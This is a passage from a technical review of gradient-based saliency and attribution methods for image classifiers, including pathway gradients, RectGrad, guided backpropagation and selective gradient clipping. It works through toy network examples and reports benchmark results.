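When h1 and g1 form the pathway, the frozen gradient times input sums to 2, while the output is 3. The missing 1 is the amount that h2 passed to g1. Freezing made that amount a constant, so it isn't attributed to any input feature. The frozen network outputs 1 at (0, 0), so 2 is the correct total for that network. The attributions therefore satisfy completeness for the frozen network, but not for the original network we wanted to explain.

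The total can also be too large. At (4, 1) the output is 5.5, and freezing only h2 gives a gradient of (1.5, 0). Multiplying this gradient by the input gives a total of 6, because it omits the effect of h2, which lowers the output by 0.5.

PruneGrad and the pathway gradient both use the gradient itself as the map, without multiplying it by the input. Completeness is therefore not guaranteed, and their maps should not be read as shares of the prediction. NeuronIntGrad's scores satisfy completeness, but the method uses them only to select neurons and does not include them in the gradient it then computes.

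The method of Liu and colleagues divides the output among individual routes, so it can score a sub-network while still accounting for the rest. It multiplies the gradients along each route and averages the product as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The contributions crossing any cut through the network then sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. At (4, 1) with a zero baseline, the route through h1 and g1 contributes 4, and the other three contribute 2, 1 and −1.5. Selecting h1 and g1 therefore accounts for 4 of the 5.5. The remaining 1.5, which a frozen gradient does not provide, is the net of 3 in positive contributions and −1.5 in negative ones.

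### Is the sub-network more linear than the network?

To justify trusting the pathway gradient, Khakzar and colleagues prove that if every neuron in a pathway is active at x, the frozen network is exactly linear within some distance of x. Pathways chosen by NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad meet this condition whenever the lowest score they keep is above zero, because an inactive neuron scores zero. The gradient is constant in a linear region, so it describes the features' effects throughout the region, not just at x.

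The proof uses a formula from Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. A ReLU network stays linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. The distance from x to the nearest switch is

radius = min over neurons j of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖

where |zⱼ| is how far the neuron's pre-activation is from zero and ‖∇zⱼ‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the pre-activation can change. A neuron whose gradient is zero drops out of the minimum. So does a frozen neuron, since it cannot switch. The neurons that remain in a pathway all have positive pre-activations, so the radius must be greater than zero.

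But the same formula also applies to the original network, where the radius is greater than zero unless some neuron with a nonzero gradient has a pre-activation of exactly zero. That happens only on the thin boundaries between linear regions. The original network is therefore locally linear at almost every input, in the sense that Khakzar and colleagues use in their propositions, although their poster states that it is not. Lee and colleagues checked the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on an ordinary fully connected network and found that each image lay strictly inside a different linear region.

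Requiring every neuron in the pathway to be active is also stronger than necessary. Suppose we freeze only h2 at (2, 1), which leaves the dead neuron g2 in the pathway. The pre-activation of g2 is x1 − 3 = −1, so x1 has to rise by 1 before g2 switches on. The frozen network is therefore linear within a radius of 1, even though g2 is dead.

The real difference can only be in the size of the region where the gradient is constant, which is very small in ordinary networks. The median radius in Lee and colleagues' MNIST network was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image by about 0.004, more than six times the median radius. A gradient that is constant only over such small changes is of little use. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) likewise describes the regions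 of normally trained networks as too small to give meaningful guarantees.

In the small network, freezing does enlarge the region:

| Neuron | \|z\| at (2, 1) | ‖∇z‖, full network | Distance | ‖∇z‖ with h2 and g2 frozen | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | frozen | none |
| g1 | 3 | √2 | 2.12 | 1 | 3 |
| g2 | 1 | √10 | 0.32 | frozen | none |

The radius of the linear region rises from 0.32 to 2. It was small mainly because g2, an inactive neuron, was close to switching on. Freezing g2 alone raises the radius to 1 and leaves the gradient at (1, 1), because an inactive neuron passes no gradient. The radius can therefore triple without any change in the attribution. When the attribution does change, it is because freezing has blocked active paths, and a larger linear region doesn't show whether blocking them was right.

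Freezing every neuron makes the output constant, so the radius is infinite and the gradient is zero. Freezing only some neurons involves the same trade-off. At (2, 1.5), the original network's output is 3.5, which matches the prediction from the plain gradient at (2, 1). The frozen network also stays linear at that point, but its output is 3 because it does not depend on x2.

### Why the region can shrink

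Freezing takes neurons out of the minimum, which can only increase the radius or leave it unchanged. It also removes some of the routes that reach the surviving neurons, which changes their gradients. If the removed routes had been cancelling the remaining ones, a gradient can become steeper, which can shrink the radius.

A network with one input shows how:

- u = ReLU(x)
- v = ReLU(x)
- k = ReLU(u − 0.9·v)
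- y = k + 0.9·v

At x = 1, u and v are both 1, k is 0.1 and y is 1. The pre-activation of k changes at a rate of only 0.1 because the routes through u and v nearly cancel, so its distance to switching is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The distances for u and v are also 1, so the radius is 1.

v contributes zero to the output because its direct positive effect exactly cancels its negative effect through k, so both NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad would leave it out first. Once v is frozen at 1, the pre-activation of k is x − 0.9, which changes at a rate of 1 with respect to x. The distance falls to 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, a tenth of what it was. The propositions still hold because 0.1 is greater than zero, but the frozen network is less stable than the original.

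Whether the typical region grows in a large classifier has to be measured, and Khakzar and colleagues report no radii. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the nearest boundary stays comparable to one over the number of neurons throughout training. If a frozen network behaves like an ordinary network with fewer neurons, keeping a tenth of them multiplies the distance by about ten. That would raise a median of 0.0006 to 0.006, or about one and a half grey levels in one pixel. This estimate is crude because a pathway's neurons are not a random sample, but it suggests a modest gain.

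Classifiers such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also use max-pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues note that their formula does not carry over directly to max-pooling. The gradient can jump when a different activation becomes the largest, even if no ReLU switches on or off.

If the main goal is stable gradients, a network can be trained to have them. Lee and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards large regions, and the median radius on MNIST rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%. When they accepted 97% accuracy, the median radius rose to 0.0297. These gradients describe the whole network, but that network differs from the one ordinary training would produce.

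### Choosing the sparsity

Khakzar and colleagues chose PruneGrad's sparsity by allowing the output to change by 15% on average. On 1,000 ImageNet validation images, this corresponded to removing 70% of the neurons in ResNet-50. For the smaller datasets, they set the threshold using a tenth of the training images. A single threshold then applies to every image, so the change for a given image can be well above or below 15%.

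In the three networks examined, about half of the neurons could be removed without changing the output. Removing more than about 80% changed the output a lot, and the maps began to lose parts of the object. The 70% setting lies between these two levels.

The sparsity figure overstates how severe the restriction is. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, about half of the neurons were dead for a typical image, which probably explains most of the half that could be removed without loss. Removing dead neurons changes neither the output nor the gradient, as g2 showed. If half of ResNet-50's neurons are dead, then a sparsity of 70% removes 40% of the live ones, and a sparsity of 50% leaves the map unchanged. A fixed sparsity also affects images unequally. At 70%, it would remove a quarter of the live neurons for an image that activates 40% of the network, and half for one that activates 60%.

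The 15% rule does not work for freezing, because the network's output stays the same however many neurons are frozen. Khakzar and colleagues used 70% again for ResNet-50 and 90% for VGG-16, but gave no rule for choosing these values. They also showed maps at several sparsity levels and described the sparser ones as revealing more critical features. That follows if the ranking is right, but the maps are not evidence that it is, because a sparser pathway has fewer routes and usually produces a more concentrated map whether or not the discarded evidence mattered.

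In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023) objected to using one sparsity for all images, since some images need more neurons than others. They trained a second network to predict a pathway from the classifier's activations, with one penalty for changing the classifier's prediction and another for keeping neurons, so the number of neurons kept can vary between images. On AlexNet and CIFAR-10, replacing this component with one that used a global sparsity raised the average loss of confidence from 14.4% to 17.7% and lowered accuracy from 77.12% to 76.97%. Letting the sparsity vary seems to help a little, although the replacement also changed the form of the mask.

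Their experiments also show that pruning can change a network's output substantially without changing the predicted class. They pruned VGG-11, a smaller version of VGG-16, to the pathways that NeuronMCT selected, at the average sparsity of their own pathways. The pruned network still classified 99.90% of the images correctly, but lost 95.31% of its confidence on average. With their own pathways the loss was 23.80%, which is less impressive than it looks because they trained the selecting network to preserve the output. The absolute accuracies also call for caution, because the table lists 99.93% for the full AlexNet, far above its normal accuracy on ImageNet, even though the images came from ImageNet and were shrunk to CIFAR-10 size.

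The large loss of confidence matters for PruneGrad, which takes its gradient from the pruned network, but much less for the pathway gradient, because freezing leaves the original output and its confidence unchanged. Removing thousands of neurons together can disable the network even when each one is unimportant enough to leave out of an explanation.

Moakhar and colleagues choose the sparsity one layer at a time, starting with the last layer and working backward. For each layer, they pick the value that gives the most accurate saliency maps on a small set of examples, and fix it before moving on. To measure accuracy, they train the classifier to change its answer when a small emoji appears in the picture, so they know the emoji is the cause. They tune the sparsities separately for each attribution method, and about 100 examples are enough. When they tuned them for pictures of what a neuron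 responds to, some of the final layers of ResNet-50 lost at least 95% of their weights.

Moakhar and colleagues choose the sparsity based on the quality of the explanation instead of the size of the network, which makes more sense than a fixed percentage. The weakness of their approach is that an emoji is a cause confined to one small area, so the best sparsity for finding it may be too high for an image where the evidence is spread out. They acknowledge this limit and also test on unaltered images.

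Sparsity may help even when it isn't tailored to each image. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 once for all inputs, removing parts with small weights, and reports that moderate pruning made its saliency maps sparser and more faithful. Those maps explain the pruned model, so they don't show what the original relied on. But they raise the possibility that some of the benefit credited to choosing neurons for each image comes from having fewer of them.

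### Do neurons stand for groups of pixels?

Khakzar and colleagues also argue that scoring neurons helps explain pixels, because it indirectly scores groups of correlated pixels. The pixels of an object are correlated, and a good classifier would still recognise a dog with one pixel missing, so scoring each pixel separately understates the importance of the dog. Scoring the whole group at once would be better, but an image with N pixels has 2^N possible groups. Methods that search for a group directly have to add assumptions, such as that the group is small and smooth, and without them the search can find adversarial patterns. Khakzar and colleagues argue that a trained network has already learned which pixels go together, and that each of its neurons responds to such a group.

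Some of the evidence fits the idea that a neuron can represent a meaningful group of pixels, even when each pixel means little alone. For a photograph of a bird, the researchers generated an image that strongly activates the highest-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer, and it showed features of a bird's eye.

However, Khakzar and colleagues overstate the problem with scoring pixels. They write that removing a single pixel from an object would not affect an ideal classifier in any combination with other pixels. This cannot be true of every pixel. If we start from a blank image and add the pixels one at a time, the output has to rise at some point, so the pixel added at that point affects the classifier. The Shapley value averages each pixel's effect over all possible orders, so it gives redundant pixels some credit. In the earlier example of two inputs whose sum saturates at 1, each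 has a Shapley value of 0.5. Their criticism applies to removing one pixel from the complete image, and to approximations that behave the same way.

The argument also depends on each neuron's weights defining one group of correlated pixels, which is not always the case. Moakhar and colleagues cite a neuron that responds equally strongly to parts of cars and to the paws of cats, so its importance for a cat picture is not evidence about cars. This may do limited harm for a single cat picture, where only the paws are present to activate the neuron. But the gradient passing down through the neuron uses all of its active connections, including any that mainly serve to detect cars. Moakhar and colleagues suggest that their pruning improves saliency maps because it removes such connections, but they say this explanation still needs more evidence.

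Neurons in hidden layers can be redundant, just as pixels can. A network may have several neurons that detect the same ear, so removing one may not change the output. If correlation makes pixels the wrong units to score, it is also a reason against scoring neurons individually.

The last step, from neurons back to pixels, is the weakest. The neuron scores determine which neurons are kept, and each pixel's score is then its ordinary gradient through those neurons, rather than a score shared by the whole group of pixels that activates a neuron. In the small network at (2, 1), g1 responds to both inputs and has a contribution of 3. When the pathway is h1 and g1, the map is (1, 0), so the first input gets all the credit and the second gets none, even though both activate g1.

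Khakzar and colleagues support the argument by comparing each neuron-based method with the same score applied directly to pixels, and the neuron-based versions did better on their benchmarks. But the comparison changes more than the unit being scored. The pixel version of NeuronMCT is gradient times input, so its map includes the brightness of the photograph, while the pathway gradient is not multiplied by the input. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen live neurons would be a more direct control, because it would change only which neurons remain and keep the type of gradient and the sparsity the same.

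## Rules that choose the sub-network during the backward pass

PruneGrad and the pathway gradient rank the neurons first and then send a gradient through the chosen ones. The methods in this section instead choose neurons during the backward pass, using a rule that determines whether the gradient passes through each neuron it reaches. The sub-network consists of the neurons it passes through. Ordinary backpropagation already has one such rule, since a dead neuron blocks the gradient, but these methods add stricter ones.

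### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution began as a way to see what excites a hidden neuron, not as an explanation of the network's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, set all but one of a layer's activations to zero and ran the network in reverse from that layer. At a max-pooling layer, they returned the signal to the position of the maximum. They then replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's filters backward. To check the result, they covered parts of the photograph with a grey square. Activity in the neuron's channel dropped sharply when the square hid the pattern seen in the reconstruction.

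Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, noted that deconvolution is an ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. It produced no recognisable images from the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. They replaced it with guided backpropagation, which lets a gradient pass through a ReLU only if the neuron is active and the gradient arriving from above is positive. They dropped negative gradients because these belong to neurons that lower the activation they wanted to visualise.

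Write z for a neuron's pre-activation and R for the gradient arriving at its output. The rules and their results on the small network are:

| Method | Gradient passed down | At (2, 1) | At (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | [z > 0] · R | (1, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Deconvolution | [R > 0] · R | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | [z > 0] · [R > 0] · R | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) |

Deconvolution ignores whether a neuron was active. At (2, 1) it sends 0.5 back through g2, which is inactive. This raises the gradient at h1 to 1.5 and lowers the gradient at h2 to −0.5, which the rule then replaces with zero. The map therefore depends on a neuron that contributed nothing to the output. Guided backpropagation avoids this, and at (2, 1) it matches the plain gradient because no negative gradient arises.

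*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) states that, under guided backpropagation, a pixel stands out only if some route links it to the output through active neurons and positive derivatives. Such a route is necessary but not sufficient, because the rule tests the total arriving at each neuron, not each route separately. At (4, 1), the route from x2 through h2 and g1 meets the condition, but x2 scores zero because h2 receives 1 from g1 and −1.5 from g2, and the rule sets the negative total to zero.

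### RectGrad

Kim, Seo and colleagues introduced Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. Their rule looks at the product of the neuron's activation a and the arriving gradient:

gradient passed down = [a · R > τ] · R

The threshold τ is the qth percentile of these products within the layer. Kim and colleagues mostly used q = 98, so about 2% of the neurons in each layer pass a gradient. At the input, the method multiplies the gradient by the input values and replaces negative scores with zero.

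With a threshold of 1.5, the calculation at (2, 1) goes as follows:

1. At g1 the product is 3 · 1 = 3, so the gradient passes. At g2 it is 0 · 0.5 = 0, so the gradient stops.
2. At h1 the product is 2 · 1 = 2, so the gradient passes. At h2 it is 1 · 1 = 1, so the gradient stops.
3. The gradient at the input is (1, 0), and the scores are (2, 0).

The value 1.5 is halfway between the two products in each layer, so it corresponds to q = 50. Freezing h2 and g2 gives the same result.

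Guided backpropagation is the special case τ = 0, once its map is multiplied by the input and its negative scores are removed. Activations are never negative, so a · R is positive exactly when both a and R are positive. Adding a tiny positive constant to every activation gives deconvolution instead, because a is then positive even at inactive neurons and only the sign of R matters.

Because so many activations are zero, raising the percentile q has an uneven effect. Kim and colleagues found that maps for ImageNet photographs hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80, probably because the threshold stays near zero there. With a threshold near zero, RectGrad is nearly the same as guided backpropagation times input. For a photograph of a butterfly, the maps showed the insect with nearby flowers or grass when q was between 80 and 90, and mainly the spots on its wings when q was above 95. At q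 = 0 the maps were incomprehensible. The formula suggests this is because the threshold is then the lowest product in the layer, which is usually negative, so even a dead neuron's product of zero passes.

### How this differs from a fixed selection

RectGrad and NeuronMCT both score neurons by multiplying activation by gradient, but they can select different ones. NeuronMCT ranks all neurons in the network together, so it may keep far more in some layers than in others. RectGrad sets a separate threshold for each layer. If the threshold is positive, every neuron RectGrad selects has an unblocked path to the output, because otherwise no gradient would have reached it. NeuronMCT does not guarantee that the neurons it selects have such a path.

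RectGrad also uses signed products, whereas NeuronMCT takes absolute values. Kim and colleagues defend this choice with the function

f = a₁ + 10·a₂ − 100·a₃ + 1000·a₄ + b

at the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The largest activation is a₁ and the largest gradient belongs to a₄, which is zero and contributes nothing. By absolute contribution a₃ comes first, with −100, and by signed contribution a₂ does, with 20. They choose a₂ because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so they count a neuron as important if it raises that score. They also compared maps from a version that used absolute values below the last layer, and it often highlighted background. As with NeuronIntGrad, the signed ranking finds only what supports the class, even though a₃ had five times as much effect as a₂.

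Third, RectGrad computes each product from a gradient that the layers above have already filtered, which can change the product's sign. At (4, 1), h2 receives −0.5 in the full network, so a signed ranking would put it last. With a threshold of 0.75 in both layers, RectGrad blocks the gradient at g2, because the product there is 1 · 0.5 = 0.5. This removes the −1.5 that g2 would have sent to h2. Only the 1 from g1 arrives, so h2's product is 1 and its gradient passes. The final scores are (4, 1), so x2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Kim and colleagues argue layer by layer that if the rule finds the influential neurons in one layer, it finds them in the layer below. That holds only for influence through the neurons already selected.

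### Do irrelevant features cause the noise?

The argument for filtering at every layer is that gradient maps are noisy because, according to Kim and colleagues, networks do not discard irrelevant features during the forward pass. Those features activate neurons, and the active neurons pass gradients back, so the map highlights irrelevant parts of the input.

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10-pixel patch of random values, then trained a small convolutional network on the altered images. The patch carried no information about the class. Test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on intact images. The gradient maps were still nonzero inside the patch, and Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be inaccurate.

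That conclusion rests on a confusion between what is useful for the task and what affects the network's output. The quantitative version of the test, as described, uses the same patch for all the images. When the corner of every image is the same, training doesn't push the network to become insensitive to it, because later layers can absorb its constant effect like a bias. If the patch changed, the output might well change too, and a nonzero gradient would then be correct. The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight something useless for classification, which is a good reason to want a different kind of score but is not evidence that the gradient misdescribes the network.

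In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and blocked out hidden activations in random order, either those over the object or those over the background. Blocking object activations did more to reduce the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. They left counting the activations to later work. The blocking test supports their account better than the patch does, because it measures effects on the output, but it shows only that the background matters less than the object.

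They also traced the gradients back through Inception v4, a large image classifier. Small background gradients in the upper layers grew as the backward pass multiplied them by each layer's weights. RectGrad removed them before they could grow. Thresholding a finished gradient map did not have the same effect, because by then the background scores were as large as the others.

Noise can also have a purely geometric cause. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied convolutions that move two pixels at a time to shrink the image. Some pixels are then multiplied by different filter weights from their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient regardless of the image. Herdt and colleagues trained smoother replacements for these layers, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. Averaged over the ImageNet models and layers, DeepLIFT maps from the modified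 networks scored 2.14% better on insertion but 11.8% worse on deletion. They suggest a likely reason is that the original network depends on some pixels more than on their neighbours, in which case part of the checkerboard would be accurate. This mechanism cannot explain the noise in the CIFAR-10 network of Kim and colleagues, because that network shrank its images by max-pooling.

### RectGrad's scores

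On the network trained with the patch, RectGrad and DeepLIFT assigned the patch little attribution, while the other methods assigned it noticeably more. The patch received the least from a version of RectGrad that spreads the gradient over each max-pooling window in proportion to the activations. RectGrad also assigned the least attribution to the background and produced the smoothest maps.

For a test closer to faithfulness, Kim and colleagues used ROAR and its counterpart, keep and retrain (KAR), which removes the lowest-scoring pixels instead of the highest. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 at each of five levels of removal. Lower is better in both columns:

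| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad leads gradient times input by 0.0023 in ROAR, which is too little to support a ranking with three networks per level. Its lead in KAR is large. A new network evidently doesn't need the pixels RectGrad ranks last, which is consistent with a method that discards weak evidence at every layer. The shape of the remaining region may also have helped, because a class-specific outline counts against a method in ROAR but in its favour in KAR, where accuracy is supposed to stay high.

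### Reconstructing the image

Guided backpropagation produces the sharpest maps of the older methods, and for a while that was the main argument for using it. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that the sharpness comes largely from copying the input image. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, regardless of which class is being explained.

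The reason is easiest to see for a single patch p of the image. The gradient arriving at the patch is a sum over filters

Σᵢ Tᵢ · wᵢ

where wᵢ is filter i and Tᵢ is the gradient that the rule let through. Guided backpropagation includes a filter only if wᵢ · p is positive, so every included filter leans towards p. In other respects the filters point in random directions. The multipliers Tᵢ are all positive, so when many filters are added up, the random parts cancel and the shared lean remains. The sum points along p, and repeating this over all the patches redraws the picture. The class affects only the multipliers, whose average is the same for every class. With the plain gradient, half of the multipliers are negative, so the lean cancels too and leaves noise.

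The number of filters needed for a good copy depends on the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand are enough when filters cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters reproduced an image better than a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons. Deconvolution gives noise in the same random network because it ignores which filters were active. Adding max-pooling makes deconvolution copy the image too, since the position of each maximum usually marks an active neuron.

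Training makes the copy selective because the first layers learn to respond to edges, so flat patches drop out and outlines survive. Later layers remove more. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that this filtering hardly depended on the class. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the plain gradient a great deal but left the guided map almost the same.

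This objection is less of a problem for Zeiler and Fergus's original purpose. They wanted to recover the part of the image that had activated a neuron, and they expected the result to resemble the photograph. The objection becomes a serious problem when someone uses that result to explain why the network chose a class.

Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised, which became well-known evidence against the method. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced part of that result to a bug in the code, which had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomised. The maps do depend on the early layers, as the account of Nie and colleagues predicts, because those layers determine which patches get through, but they are still insensitive to the last layers.

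### Does RectGrad escape?

Guided backpropagation is a special case of RectGrad, so the finding could apply to RectGrad too. Kim and colleagues argue that the proof does not, because it assumes Gaussian quantities, whereas the product of an activation and a gradient is not Gaussian, and because RectGrad's threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the test with adversarial images on Inception v4. RectGrad's maps changed a lot, and they report that only its maps matched the new classes, though in some examples no method's maps changed much.

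The same reasoning applies to RectGrad in the random network, even though RectGrad falls outside the proof's assumptions. With a positive threshold, RectGrad includes a filter only if wᵢ · p and the arriving gradient are both positive and their product is large. Every included filter therefore has a positive component along p. Its other components are still random and every multiplier is still positive, so the expected sum still points along p. However, more filters pass for high-contrast patches, and with 2% of the neurons passing, the network needs more filters for the random components to cancel.

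The adversarial test is weaker than it looks, because altering an image also changes which early neurons are active, and a map can change for that reason without depending on the class. Sixt and colleagues tested the dependence directly on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images and the recommended q = 98. They randomised the layers from the top down and also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. RectGrad failed, as did guided backpropagation and deconvolution, because its maps hardly depended on the later layers, which distinguish classes such as cat and dog.

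Sixt and colleagues also offer a reason why rules that discard negative signals tend to fail in this way. Their proof covers the z⁺ rule, which multiplies the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Such matrices make different signals more alike. For example, multiplying the orthogonal signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two more multiplications give (14, 13) and (13, 14). After enough layers the two signals differ only in overall size. Normalising the map removes that difference, so the map no longer depends on the signal chosen at the output. DeepLIFT, the only modified rule they tested that clearly passed, lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass. RectGrad has a sensible reason for keeping only supporting neurons, but that choice can make the whole map less sensitive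 to the output being explained.

### Matching the output or preserving the activations

Guided backpropagation and RectGrad use each neuron's activation on the original image. Many other methods alter the image, which also changes the activations, and observe the output. An altered image can produce the same output as the original with different activations inside the network, but if the activations at every layer are the same, the output must be too, because each layer receives the same input as before.

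The small network makes the two kinds of match disagree. Compare two altered versions of (2, 1):

| Input | g1 | g2 | Output | Mean squared change in g1 and g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), original | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| (1.5, 0.75) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Replacing the original with (2, 0) keeps the output the same but switches on g2. Reducing both features by a quarter instead lowers the output without changing the computation, so it is a much better substitute when judged by activations.

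In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), Zhang and McMillan call the first property external faithfulness and the second internal faithfulness. They set out to find what happens when a method pursues the first and nothing else. Their optimiser searches for masks that keep a fixed share of the image's pixels and make the probability of the predicted class as high as possible. For a removal level r and a background R of one random colour, it minimises

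−φ(α ⊙ x + (1 − α) ⊙ R) + β · | Σ α − (1 − r) · N |

where φ is the class probability, α holds a value between 0 and 1 for each of the N pixels, and the second term holds the kept share at 1 − r. The levels are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with 100 optimisation steps each, and a pixel removed at one level stays removed at the higher ones. The attribution is the average of the five masks, so the pixels that survive even the harshest removal score highest. This comes close to optimising the insertion test itself.

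### Selective gradient clipping

To protect the activations, Zhang and McMillan change the backward pass of each optimisation step. At every neuron in the convolutional layers, they compare the current activation with the one for the original image and look at which way the update would push it. Depending on the rule, they then set the gradient there to zero:

| Rule | Blocks an increase if | Blocks a decrease if |
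|---|---|---|
| Value matching (VM) | the activation is above its original value | it is at or below its original value |
| Inactivated value matching (IVM) | the activation is above its original value | never |
| Activated value matching (AVM) | never | it is at or below its original value |
| Inactivated binary matching (IBM) | the neuron was originally dead | never |

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already used the idea behind IBM. Its method allowed an explanation to activate a neuron only if the original image had activated it. This restriction stopped the method from producing evidence for "limousine" from a picture of a lizard, which it could otherwise do.

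If the mask on the small network has kept x1 and half of x2, the current input is (2, 0.5), with g1 = 2.5, g2 = 0.5 and an output of 2.75. The gradient with respect to x2 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so an unrestricted optimiser raises the output by removing the rest of x2, ending at (2, 0). VM, IVM and IBM don't let g2 rise, so its −1.5 disappears. The gradient becomes 1, and the optimiser restores x2. AVM lets g2 rise, so h2 still receives a gradient of −0.5, but AVM blocks it because h2 is already below its original value of 1. x2 then stays at 0.5 and g2 stays on.

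Freezing blocks a neuron's gradient permanently, whereas clipping blocks it in only one direction and only while the activation is on the wrong side. Clipping leaves the forward pass unchanged, so an activation can still change when gradients from other neurons update the pixels it depends on.

Zhang and McMillan derive VM from a penalty on changed activations. They weight each neuron's change by the size of its gradient γ, as a measure of how much the neuron matters. The penalty adds γ or −γ to the original gradient, giving 2γ or zero, and they absorb the factor of 2 into the step size. The weighting therefore cancels out, so the final rule protects a neuron that hardly affects the output as strictly as one that dominates it. IVM and AVM each keep one half of the rule. IBM comes from a similar penalty that depends only on whether a neuron is on or off.

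### What clipping prevented

The most striking result comes from giving the method an entirely black image, which contains nothing to explain. These are the shares of black images for which it still produced an attribution:

| Network | No clipping | VM | IVM | IBM | AVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
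| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

An optimiser can find evidence in a black image by choosing a mask that leaves black pixels on a coloured background in a shape the classifier recognises. VM, IVM and IBM stop this by preventing neurons from activating more than they did for the black image. They were designed to do this, so the test confirms that the rules work as intended more than it shows that the maps for ordinary photographs are right.

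AVM permits any increase, so its failure on AlexNet and VGG-16 is easier to explain than its success on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. Zhang and McMillan suggest that in a plain sequence of layers, raised activations lead to further raised activations, while skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it back, dilute them. That could explain the success on ResNet-50, but GoogLeNet has parallel branches and no skip connections. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, is another possible explanation, because ResNet-50 and common versions of GoogLeNet use it and the standard AlexNet and VGG-16 do not.

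On photographs, Zhang and McMillan ran the insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the masked images moved the activations of the last convolutional stage. Higher is better for insertion and cosine similarity, and lower is better for deletion and squared error:

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 squared error | VGG-16 cosine | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 squared error | ResNet-50 cosine |
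|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.619 | 0.344 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 1.494 | 0.592 |
| IBM | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.629 | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.415 | 0.757 |
| AVM | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.399 | 0.766 |
| VM | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.688 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.412 | 0.758 |
| IVM | 0.489 | 0.130 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.561 | 0.135 | 0.435 | 0.743 |
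| Grad-CAM++, a Grad-CAM variant | 0.477 | 0.119 | 0.573 | 0.640 | 0.553 | 0.142 | 0.495 | 0.708 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.755 | 0.537 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.505 | 0.701 |
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.984 | 0.370 | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.736 | 0.546 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 1.173 | 0.260 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.817 | 0.485 |

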